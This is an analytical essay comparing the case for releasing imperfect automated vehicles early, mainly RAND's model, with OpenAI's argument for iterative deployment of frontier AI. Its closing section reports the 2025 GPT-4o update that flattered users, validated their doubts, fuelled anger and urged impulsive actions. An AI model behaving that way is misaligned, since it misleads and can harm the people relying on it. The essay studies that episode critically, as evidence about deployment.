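# Releasing imperfect general-purpose AI: what the case for deploying automated vehicles early does and does not show

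## The two release decisions and why they are compared

An automated vehicle does all the driving itself, at least in some places and conditions, with no human ready to take over. The Waymo taxis that carry passengers around Los Angeles with an empty driver's seat are a familiar example, but the term excludes cars that steer and brake while their owners watch the road. General-purpose AI is a model that can do many different tasks, including ones its developer did not foresee. For example, one chatbot can translate a letter, debug a program and draft a complaint to a landlord. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was at the frontier when it came out in June 2026, but stronger models have since displaced it.

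Automated vehicles and general-purpose AI models both have faults that their makers have not found yet, and someone has to decide when to release them despite those faults. The usual case for releasing automated vehicles early is the net-benefit argument, which holds that an imperfect system should be released if it prevents more harm than it causes, compared with not releasing it. For example, if an invented fleet would prevent ten deaths a year and cause four, the argument favours running it. The cost of delay is the harm that continues, or the benefit people forgo, while release is delayed. In this example, it is six lives for each year of waiting. RAND, an American research institute, has estimated how many lives are at stake in reality.

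Developers of frontier AI rely more on iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models, often to widening groups of users, and using what they observe to make the next ones safer. For example, a developer might give a model to a hundred security firms, fix the problems they report, and release the next version to thousands. OpenAI has made iterative deployment a stated policy. This argument is based on lessons for later models, whereas the argument for releasing automated vehicles early is based on lives saved now. The two are easy to confuse, but because of this difference, it is an open question whether success with cars supports the AI case at all.

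### How an automated vehicle reaches the road

California has some of the most detailed rules for automated vehicles in the United States. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, the software and the operation around them are safe. A robotaxi company must also meet the separate requirements of a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. The new rules leave those requirements unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty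 Deployment* (2026).

The company ends up with an operating area, which it enlarges piece by piece. In November 2026 Waymo added Torrance, El Segundo and Manhattan Beach to a Los Angeles zone of 210 square miles, but passengers still could not call a ride to or from the airport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). In Denver, San Diego and Tampa the company opened rides gradually, after tens of thousands of people had signed up, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). The service has grown substantially through these small steps. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* puts Waymo's paid rides at about 50,000 a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in 2026.

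The area can also shrink. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo vehicles drove into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Within a week the DMV had barred the company from California's freeways and Waymo had suspended freeway rides in every market, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Rides on city streets continued. Soon afterwards Waymo was carrying unaccompanied thirteen-year-olds in eight cities, according to FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*. A car is therefore released for particular places, conditions and passengers, and either the company or the state can narrow that range.

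### How a frontier model reaches users

A developer first trains the model by adjusting a very large set of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model predicts text and completes tasks well. Staff then use it inside the company. This stage is not quite like testing a vehicle on a private track, because a model with internet access can do damage outside the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying reporting by Axios, describes unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones, and connects unreleased models with the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

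Testing overlaps with internal use. The developer tries to find out what the model can do, assigns it a risk level under its own framework, and decides who may have it. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, "Critical" in cybersecurity. The company used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI released the model first to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access to all approved customers of the same security programme over some weeks, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. On the day of the first release, OpenAI gave all the programme's approved customers access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, an older and less capable model.

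Governments also have a say in the release of general-purpose AI. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the administration's request, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be approving access one customer at a time. This followed an executive order asking certain companies to submit new models for review voluntarily, whereas California requires robotaxi companies to complete the DMV's steps to get a permit.

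In the last stage, the developer either runs the model as a public service or publishes its weights, the model's trained parameters. A developer running a service keeps the weights on its own computers, where it can change the model, block a user or switch the whole thing off. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies, even if it later discovers a dangerous flaw.

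### Three questions that run together

Whether a system is better than what it replaces does not depend on whether anyone has measured it or can know the answer before release. A car might already be safer than human drivers on the day its maker applies for a permit, and the maker might have no way of proving it. The public and regulators need evidence they can check, and an article in Scientific American even calls for proof that driving software improves traffic safety.

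That evidence is hard to get. Simulation helps, but Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford engineer, points out in Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* that there is no end to the simulations one could run and that the simulator may have left something out. Road tests may also be too short. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a rough figure of one mistake about every 400,000 miles for a human driver, so a manufacturer could finish California's 50,000 miles in each phase without encountering any of the situations on which the comparison with people depends.

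A regulator that allows driverless testing is permitting something nobody has yet shown to be safer, partly so that somebody can find out. A regulator can also restrict driverless cars without claiming that they crash more often than people do. When the DMV took Waymo off the freeways, it cited repeated intrusion into zones where construction workers were present, not a higher crash rate. Waymo said these encounters had caused no collision or injury. But road workers never agreed to share a closed lane with a robotaxi, and a good average safety record over all trips does not obviously justify exposing them to that risk.

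The net-benefit argument concerns whether the system is better. It assumes that someone can know this in time and that a net benefit is enough to make release permissible. Each assumption needs its own defence, for both cars and AI models.

### Who has compared the two, and why

The best-known comparisons between driving and AI in general mostly serve purposes other than defending early release. Missy Cummings and Gary Marcus use driving to warn people about AI, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use it to reassure them, and Andrej Karpathy uses it mainly to argue that AI will take longer to develop than others forecast.

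Cummings, an automation researcher and former senior safety adviser at the federal road-safety agency, compared language models with driving systems in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). A language model predicts the next word from its training data, and a driving system uses much the same statistical method to predict what is in front of it and what to do about it. Both therefore fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand. In March 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had placed the rear of the bus where an ordinary bus would end and had rejected the correct laser readings. *Deploying AI*, a set of slides by Cummings, offers the same lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

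The shared mechanism is a good reason to expect surprises from both technologies, but it does not show how frequent or how bad they will be. Some of her evidence, such as the 758 complaints about Teslas braking for no reason, also comes from cars whose owners were still supposed to be driving. She wants regulators to set operating boundaries and issue permits, but she does not oppose release, and she calls a ban on AI, or even a pause, irresponsible.

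Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of machine learning, is harsher in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*. The piece is about edge cases, the unusual situations that training data do not cover. It appeared in August 2023, days after California's utilities commission let Cruise and Waymo operate around the clock across San Francisco. Within a week of that decision, one driverless car was stuck in concrete. Marcus objected that permission to test does not prove that the cars work, and he expected the same trouble in automated medicine, virtual assistants and home robots. Three years later, Waymo provides half a million rides a week in 15 cities with cars that cannot drive everywhere. That counts against the gloomier reading of his piece, although what happened in construction zones in November 2026 supports him.

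Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an interview with Patel in October 2025, he recalled a flawless ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and said that self-driving was still far from finished. He explained this as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has its first nine. Going to 99 per cent, and then to 99.9, takes about the same effort each time, although each step removes fewer failures than the last. Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. He expects AI to spread through the economy at a similarly gradual pace wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Patel objected that today's models already come with much of the perception and common sense that driving teams had to build, and that a copy of a model costs far less than a car. Karpathy was unsure about the first point and conceded most of the second.

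Two of Karpathy's remarks matter more for release than for forecasting. He suspects that remote staff do more for driverless cars than passengers realise, though he says he does not know the details of Waymo's system. If he is right, the safety record reflects the performance of the car and its remote staff together, and "no human ready to take over" is true only of the people on board. He also disagrees with Cummings about which technology is more dangerous. She wrote that a car can kill, whereas a language model produces nonsense. He thinks the harm from a car crash is limited but the harm from bad software is "almost unbounded", and GPT-6 Cyber makes her ranking hard to defend.

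Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, find the same slow history reassuring in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Better driving software let companies drive in harder conditions, which produced better data and then better software. Safety limited how far each round could expand, so the process took over two decades. They add that the market rewarded caution, since Waymo was careful and leads, while Cruise and Uber were less careful and dropped out. They believe these differences in caution caused the outcomes. The sample is small, at four companies including Tesla, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the result depends on people being able to readily trace a crash to the company responsible. People could not do this with the harms of social media, and market pressure did not make it safe. They write that some uses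 of AI will resemble transport and others will resemble social media.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee has drawn the parallel twice. In *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry*, Lee (2024) opens with an old survey question about whether a driverless car may swerve into a wall to spare a motorcyclist, and argues that a productive safety debate needs to get specific. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) cautions against hype, likening the mood in AI to that of the self-driving industry in 2018, when Waymo was planning to buy up to 62,000 minivans.

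*What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, extends an argument about the harm of delay from driverless cars to AI policy. It discusses two driverless-car bills that Congress failed to pass after 2017, argues that the status quo may be as risky as moving ahead, and tells policymakers that they now face a similar choice with AI.

### Four tests

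Whether that step is sound depends on four things, and the two technologies may differ on each of them.

We measure a system's benefits and harms against a baseline, which is what would happen without the system. For a robotaxi trip, the baseline is the same trip with a human driver. For a general-purpose model, we usually measure harm as marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what people could already do without it. For example, a chatbot that explains how to pick a simple lock adds little risk if people can already find a manual in the library.

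Evidence depends on exposure, the amount of use over which we count harms, such as miles driven. By the Los Angeles Times's count, crashes involving Waymo taxis in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, yet the company has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023. Both can be true if the fleet is driving far more. The equivalent of a mile for a chatbot is less clear.

The net-benefit argument is safest with bounded harm, meaning harm whose worst case is limited and small compared with the benefits at stake. A single taxi can kill only the people in it and around it. Correlated failure, in which the same fault appears in many copies of a system, possibly at the same time, loosens that limit even for cars. IEEE Spectrum published Cummings's account of a driver trapped among 20 Cruise vehicles that had all lost their connection to the remote-operations centre.

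Reversibility is how far people can undo a release and its effects once they find harm. Waymo could stop its freeway rides within days of the incidents, but if one of its cars had killed a road worker, a recall could not have undone the death.

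## The argument for putting imperfect automated vehicles on the road early

In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how delaying the release of automated vehicles would affect road deaths. They compared three release policies. Under the most permissive, consumers can buy the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, which means 90 deaths over a distance on which human drivers would cause 100. Under the other two, sales begin only when the cars are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Kalra and Groves found no case in which waiting led to fewer deaths over the long term. The results ranged from about the same number of deaths to more than half a million additional deaths from waiting.

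### How the model works

The model estimates road deaths for each year in a future with automated vehicles and in one without them, and the difference is the number of lives saved. Kalra and Groves (2017) list the user's inputs in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. For the future without automated vehicles, the user specifies how fast travel grows and how much safer ordinary cars become. For the future with them, the user also specifies when they arrive, how quickly they spread, how safe they are at first and later, whether those already on the road receive the improvements, and how they affect total driving. More driving can cancel a safety gain. If a car is 10 per cent safer per mile but so convenient that people travel 15 per cent further, deaths go up.

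Kalra and Groves ran 500 combinations of these assumptions. Early release saved more lives in most combinations over the near term and in all of them over the long term. The press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

The conclusion holds in all 500 scenarios, under every mix of assumptions Kalra and Groves tried. That is useful to know, but they state that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Comparing the scenarios also cannot test an assumption they all share, such as that the first cars on sale are safer than human drivers.

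RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a start-up developing automated vehicles, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless-car project. It said that neither he nor those companies influenced the report, and that it paid for the work from gifts and operating income. This family tie to the industry is a reason to examine the model's assumptions closely. Readers can do some of that themselves, because RAND's website has a version of the model, *Enemy of Good* (2017), that lets anyone change the assumptions.

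### Where the extra lives come from

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article for general readers, compares two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of miles driven in the United States after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on near-perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more, so they reach 80 per cent of miles in 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

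The article does not break down the difference of 520,000 lives, but a rough reconstruction can. It rests on four assumptions: the cars' share of traffic rises in a straight line to 80 per cent and stays there, their safety also improves in a straight line, every car on the road gets the improvements, and about 53,000 people a year would die in crashes without the cars. That death toll is well above the 37,000 of 2016, but travel grows in RAND's example. These assumptions give totals close to both of RAND's, so it is reasonable to vary them one at a time and see how the totals change.

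| Assumed course of events | Lives saved by 2070 (rough) |
|---|---|
| On sale in 2020 at 10 per cent safer, reaching 90 per cent by 2035 | 1,110,000 |
| On sale in 2020 at 10 per cent safer, reaching 90 per cent only by 2040 | 1,090,000 |
| On sale in 2020 at 10 per cent safer, with no later improvement | 130,000 |
| On sale in 2035 at 90 per cent safer | 760,000 |
| On sale in 2040 at 90 per cent safer | 570,000 |

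Most of the gap in lives saved comes from the earlier start. If the cars released in 2020 took until 2040 to become 90 per cent safer, the same date as under the waiting policy, they would save about 25,000 fewer lives, or about 5 per cent of the gap. Few of the cars are on the road in the early years, so their safety then has little effect on the total. About 70 per cent of the gap arises after 2040, when both fleets are equally safe but the fleet released earlier carries more of the traffic.

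Learning from use has a larger effect on how long the strict policy has to wait. Suppose that developers could make the cars 90 per cent safer by 2035 without selling any. The strict policy would then release them five years sooner and save about 190,000 more lives, closing just over a third of the gap with early release. The assumption that more driving improves the cars faster therefore accounts for between 5 and 35 per cent of the gap, depending on whether one assumes slower improvement after an early release or faster improvement before a late one.

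The case for releasing a slightly safer car early depends mostly on the expectation that it will become much safer, though. Cars that went on sale in 2020 10 per cent safer and never improved would save about 130,000 lives, less than a quarter of the number that waiting would save. They would have to be about 45 per cent safer from the start to save as many lives as waiting.

### Six years after 2020

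By 2026 the cars in RAND's early scenario would cover about 12 per cent of American miles if their share grew in a straight line, or rather less if sales began slowly. Automated vehicles are still very rare when measured by miles driven, although Farrah (2025), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, told Congress on behalf of the industry's trade association that they had become "commonplace". Waymo's half a million paid rides a week come to about 260 million miles a year, assuming a generous ten miles a ride. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, according to Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's share is therefore less than a hundredth of one per cent, which is less than a thousandth of the straight-line figure. Including the smaller American operators would not raise the share much.

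Kalra and Groves were not making a prediction, so this does not refute them, but it does limit what anyone can blame on caution. No manufacturer had a car on sale in 2020 that could do all the driving without a human, so a strict regulator had nothing to hold back. RAND's figures estimate the lives lost by delaying a car that is ready, and are little help in assessing the years that engineers spend getting it ready. On the rough arithmetic above, only about 6,000 of the 1.1 million lives would have been saved by 2026 anyway.

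Companies also released automated vehicles differently from the way RAND's scenarios assumed. In those scenarios, consumers buy the cars and drive them away, whereas Waymo owns its taxis and opens service one area at a time. Several steps in the argument look stronger for Waymo's kind of release than for RAND's.

### The argument as six premises

Kalra and Groves do not set out their reasoning as a list, and they leave some of it unstated. The full net-benefit argument for cars needs something like the following:

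1. Human driving causes a large and known amount of harm.
2. The automated vehicle is already safer than the average human driver.
3. When it fails, the result is an ordinary crash.
4. Using it on the road makes it improve faster.
5. If a fleet proves dangerous, someone can stop it.
6. Early crashes will not cause a backlash that halts the technology.

If all six are true, releasing the car now should prevent more harm than waiting.

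Hardly anyone disputes the harm from human driving. Kalra's testimony gives 35,092 deaths and 2.44 million injuries in the United States in 2015, and *Advancing Transportation Equity and Safety Through Autonomous Vehicles* gives an estimated 42,915 deaths in 2021. It is less clear how much of this harm automated vehicles could prevent. Advocates point out that human error causes more than 90 per cent of crashes. Because machines can make errors of their own, it doesn't follow that removing human error could cut deaths by as much as 94 per cent, a common inference that *Does non-motorists' safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change* repeats. According to Kalra, alcohol plays a part in 29 per cent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and drowsiness in 2.5 per cent. Even if these never overlapped, more than half of fatal crashes would involve none of them, and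 to prevent those the car must drive better than a sober, attentive person.

Critics can add that there are other ways to save the same lives. RAND's *The Road to Zero* recommends stronger enforcement, safer road design, lower speeds where crashes are likely, and better emergency care. If governments did all this, human driving would become less deadly, and releasing automated vehicles early would save fewer lives. But that isn't a reason to delay their release, because governments can do both, and *The Road to Zero* includes automated vehicles in its plan. The model also lets users assume that ordinary cars become safer over time.

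### Knowing that the car is safer

A more serious problem is that the model assumes the car is as safe as the user specifies, such as "10 per cent safer", while a regulator has no such assurance. *Rand's AV Study* (2017), a sceptical blog post, points out that somebody credible would have to recognise when the cars become safer than human drivers, and that others would have to listen. Kalra agrees that this is a gap, and told Congress that it may be impossible to know how safe an automated vehicle is before widespread use. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) found no standard way even to define the safety of these vehicles, and the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) says manufacturers still lack consensus on design standards.

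The permissive policy saves the most lives in the model, but its safety threshold is the hardest to check because it requires only a small advantage over human drivers. Kalra explained in a slide presentation that the number of miles needed to detect a difference between automated vehicles and human drivers depends on how large the difference is. A small advantage takes far more driving to confirm than a large one.

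Her answer is that regulators should allow a few cars at first, collect data, and permit more as the cars meet stricter criteria. An error would do limited damage because the fleet would still be small when someone noticed it. This is a good reply, and it is close to what California does. However, it defends cautious expansion, while the figure of 1.1 million lives is for general sale. Waymo's crash record now supplies some of the missing evidence, but only for Waymo's cars in the places where they drive.

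Kalra also suggested to Congress that one could argue for releasing cars that are not yet as safe as the average driver, if developers used early deployment to improve them rapidly. Because these cars would not already be safer, the argument depends almost entirely on what developers learn from deployment. Some people would die in the early years for the sake of others later, and releasing such cars is much harder to justify to them than releasing a car that lowers everyone's risk from the first day.

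Even a car that is safer on average may be worse for some people. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports an argument by Lin that a fall in total deaths could still be unethical if it came at the expense of one group. For example, a city's road deaths might fall from 100 to 80 while deaths among its cyclists rose from 5 to 10. The net-benefit argument counts every death equally, so it doesn't answer this objection. But a regulator could require that no group of road users end up worse off, and cars could meet that condition without being near-perfect.

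### How the cars fail, learn and stop

Automated vehicles make mistakes that people don't. *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* discusses a collision between a Cruise taxi and an emergency vehicle in San Francisco, and suggests that the taxi may have noticed something odd and braked hard in the junction. The essay rejects the comparison with teenage drivers, who are known for bad judgement and distraction, and calls the cars' errors an entirely new category. That matters for predicting crashes, but a new kind of error can still cause a familiar kind of crash. This one was a collision between two vehicles at one junction, which a model that counts deaths per mile can account for.

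Hacking is harder to include in RAND's model because nobody knows what death rate to enter for a mass attack that has never happened. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* notes that the model leaves out the possibility of terrorists taking control of the vehicles and using them as weapons. Groves replied that the cars would need very strong safeguards against such surprises. He is surely right, but this means the model assumes a level of security that developers have to provide. Its 500 scenarios are informative only if such attacks stay rare or small.

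Kalra compares automated vehicles to new human drivers, whom we license at a fairly low standard because they need practice to become good. Automated vehicles likewise improve by encountering what she calls "all sorts of weird scenarios". But in her testimony she also describes "shadow mode", which lets developers gain experience without giving the software control. A person drives while the software decides what it would have done, and engineers compare the two. With enough customers' cars running in this mode, a developer could gather evidence in weeks or months instead of decades. RAND acknowledges that waiting might cause few extra deaths if the cars could improve rapidly without wide deployment, but considers this implausible. If shadow mode works well, it is more plausible than RAND suggests.

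Kalra cautions that shadow mode is unproven, may be expensive, and may not be an option for a company without a fleet of human-driven cars. It also can't show how other road users would have reacted to the software's choices, because they react to what the human driver does. Some learning probably does require letting the software control the car. Waymo's experience suggests that this doesn't require mass sales, since the company has improved its system while its cars made up a tiny share of national traffic.

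In its two examples, where the cars only get safer, RAND pays little attention to the premise that someone can stop a bad fleet. That premise is doubtful for the consumer cars in those examples, which would cover about 30 per cent of American miles by 2035. A regulator who found a serious fault would have to take away the cars that millions of people use to get to work. A software update might fix the fault, if engineers understood it. Stopping a taxi company is easier. Waymo ended freeway rides in all its markets within a week of the trouble in construction zones, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023.

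### Backlash, and a threshold in the middle

Public reaction is the weakest point in the case for putting automated cars on general sale once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. If such cars covered 2 per cent of American miles in a year like 2016, they would cause about 670 deaths, where human drivers would have caused about 740. Reporters could name all 670 victims and describe what the software did, but nobody could tell which 70 or so people would otherwise have died.

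Kalra warned in RAND's article that a major backlash, even against a relatively safe car, "could grind the industry to a halt" and potentially lead to the greatest loss of life over time. Groves told Transport Topics that the technology might be put "on ice for 20 years". There is some evidence for their concern. In 2018 a vehicle that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* reports that commercialisation slowed afterwards.

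Work on automated vehicles slowed but did not stop after Uber's fatal crash. Federal investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" along with gaps in regulation, and other companies carried on. Waymo kept growing after California suspended Cruise. In both cases the company that had the crash suffered most of the damage, although neither case shows how the public would react to hundreds of deaths a year.

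Waiting for near-perfect cars may not prevent a backlash either. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* cites evidence that people want automated vehicles to be multiple orders of magnitude safer than human drivers. RAND's strictest policy would release cars that are 90 per cent safer, which is only one order of magnitude, since they would cause a tenth of the deaths. If people acted on what they say they want, even this policy would release the cars too soon. Waymo's passengers seem more tolerant, but unlike pedestrians, they chose to use the cars.

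The rough arithmetic shows how likely a backlash would have to be to make waiting the better choice. Suppose that a crash in 2025 kept the cars off the road until 2045, when near-perfect ones went on sale. Early release would then save about 400,000 lives by 2070, rather than the 1.1 million it would save without the backlash. Waiting until 2040 would save 570,000. On these figures, waiting is better only if such a halt is more than about 75 per cent likely. The threshold would be higher still if waiting also carried a risk of backlash.

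A shorter wait is easier to defend. If the cars went on sale in 2025 and were 30 per cent safer, they would save about 930,000 lives, some 180,000 fewer than with release in 2020. If waiting those five years removed the risk of a 20-year halt, the wait would be worthwhile if that risk was more than about one in four. Nobody has a good estimate of the risk, but one in four is plausible.

Kalra reached a similar view without this calculation. She said the right threshold is probably somewhere between cars that are just better than average and cars that are nearly perfect. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes the full report as also saying that a "middle ground" may save the most lives overall. This conclusion comes from Kalra and Groves's judgement of what the public will tolerate. The 500 scenarios don't support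 it, because the 10 per cent policy saved more lives over the long term than both stricter policies in every one.

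## The argument for releasing frontier AI in steps

OpenAI has made its case for iterative deployment in two documents. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it thought a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans, would be better than a sudden one. It argued that releasing weaker versions first would minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI went further and claimed that, if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

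### Five premises

OpenAI doesn't number its premises, but the two documents together rely on these:

1. AI progress is continuous, so each model is a modest step beyond the last.
2. Real use reveals what tests miss.
3. What developers learn from one model helps them make the next one safer.
4. Society adapts as it meets each model.
5. People gain benefits in the meantime.

OpenAI wants to learn from how people use its AI systems because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, which makes planning hard. But in 2025 it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Society also needs time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and pass regulation, and OpenAI wants that to happen while the stakes are "relatively low". It thinks more use of AI will generally do good, and that wide access will improve research and make power less concentrated.

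Some of these premises resemble premises of the argument for automated vehicles.

| Premise for AI | Nearest premise for cars | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is continuous | None | A new car still only drives, but a new AI model may do things the last one could not |
| Real use reveals what tests miss | Use on the road makes the car improve faster | Closely |
| Lessons carry over to the next model | Use on the road makes the car improve faster | Fairly closely, though the next AI model may differ more from the last |
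| Society adapts | Early crashes will not cause a backlash | Loosely, since both concern how the public reacts |
| People gain benefits meanwhile | The car is already safer than the average driver | Loosely, since the AI premise does not set benefits against harms |

The driving argument also assumes that a failure is no worse than an ordinary crash and that someone can stop a dangerous fleet. Neither assumption is among OpenAI's five premises, though the company wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of upsides and downsides shifted, for example because releases empowered malicious actors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 explained that, in the areas of severe risk the company tracks, its models had so far been safe to deploy because they weren't capable enough to do severe harm even without safeguards. The company expected that to change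 soon. By September 2026 it had rated GPT-6 Astra a "critical" cybersecurity risk, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. The early releases were low-risk experiments largely because the models were weak, so their good record is poor evidence about the strongest models now.

### Learning in place of a net benefit

A car that is safer than the average human driver saves lives from the first day, whether or not anyone learns from it. The argument for iterative deployment does not depend on an immediate net benefit. Suppose that a chatbot saves its users 30 million dollars in a year but helps swindlers steal 50 million. The net-benefit argument counts against releasing it, but the argument for iterative deployment could still favour release if the developer learned enough from how the swindlers used it to prevent 100 million dollars of theft with the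 next model.

OpenAI defends releasing its models partly by what it learns from doing so and partly by the good it believes they do. But its argument never requires it to show that a particular model prevents more harm than it causes. That makes the argument easier to defend and also easier to abuse, because a developer can call almost any failure a lesson afterwards. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, calling OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that learning by release also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. The argument could still be right, but OpenAI's commercial interest in it is a reason to ask for evidence.

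This argument depends mostly on learning from releases, as did Kalra's suggestion about releasing cars that are not yet as safe as the average driver. It therefore matters whether a developer could have learned the same thing from a smaller trial, and whether it acts on what it learns. The economist Joshua Gans has modeled learning through adoption, but OpenAI's releases provide more direct evidence.

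### The dispute over GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into gibberish. OpenAI held back the full model because it feared misuse, but gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration. Many academics thought the fear was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version and, months after that, the full model.

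In its 2025 document, OpenAI wrote that its approach to GPT-2 reflected an outdated view that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, developers could prepare only by practising on weak models, and would treat them with "outsized caution".

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the GPT-2 decision, accused the company of rewriting its history. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, as iterative deployment recommends, and that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because OpenAI, in its new account, seemed to him to treat concerns as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and to "just keep shipping" without such evidence.

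Brundage has the stronger argument about the history, because OpenAI did release GPT-2 in stages in 2019, whatever the people who planned the release believed about AGI. GPT-2's harmlessness doesn't settle whether OpenAI was too cautious, because nobody knew the outcome in advance. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately. Releasing the model in stages let the company test whether it was harmless while they could still switch it off.

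The disagreement affects what developers should do with the next model. Brundage would take small steps when the danger is uncertain. A developer who follows OpenAI's 2025 account would be more cautious with models that appear more powerful. Mowshowitz objects that when capabilities grow exponentially, people who wait for observable effects will always respond too late. This seems right, at least for models whose first serious failure could be very harmful.

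Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts the continuity premise more directly. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. OpenAI's systems may differ a lot from their predecessors, and he was not convinced by its argument that they don't. When Waymo added Torrance to its Los Angeles zone, most of what its engineers had learned in neighboring areas presumably still applied. Enabling a chatbot to use a computer by itself is a bigger change. Mowshowitz lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, among the plausible jumps so far. Such jumps can happen even if progress is smooth on average, because a model that improves a little at everything can still become able to do something new.

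### What testing missed in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and considered the change too subtle to announce. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

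According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was misbehaving. To reduce the harm, they changed its system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this probably weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

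OpenAI's testing had missed the update's sycophancy. The automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. A small number of ordinary users then tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

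This gives the learning premise less support than it seems to. Public use exposed the fault within about three days, but OpenAI could have caught it earlier by listening to its testers, whose warning it overruled. The small trial was also real use, and it misled the company because it measured whether people liked the answers. A model that flatters people will do well on that measure. More people giving the same ratings would probably not have helped, because whether real use reveals a fault depends on what the developer looks for.

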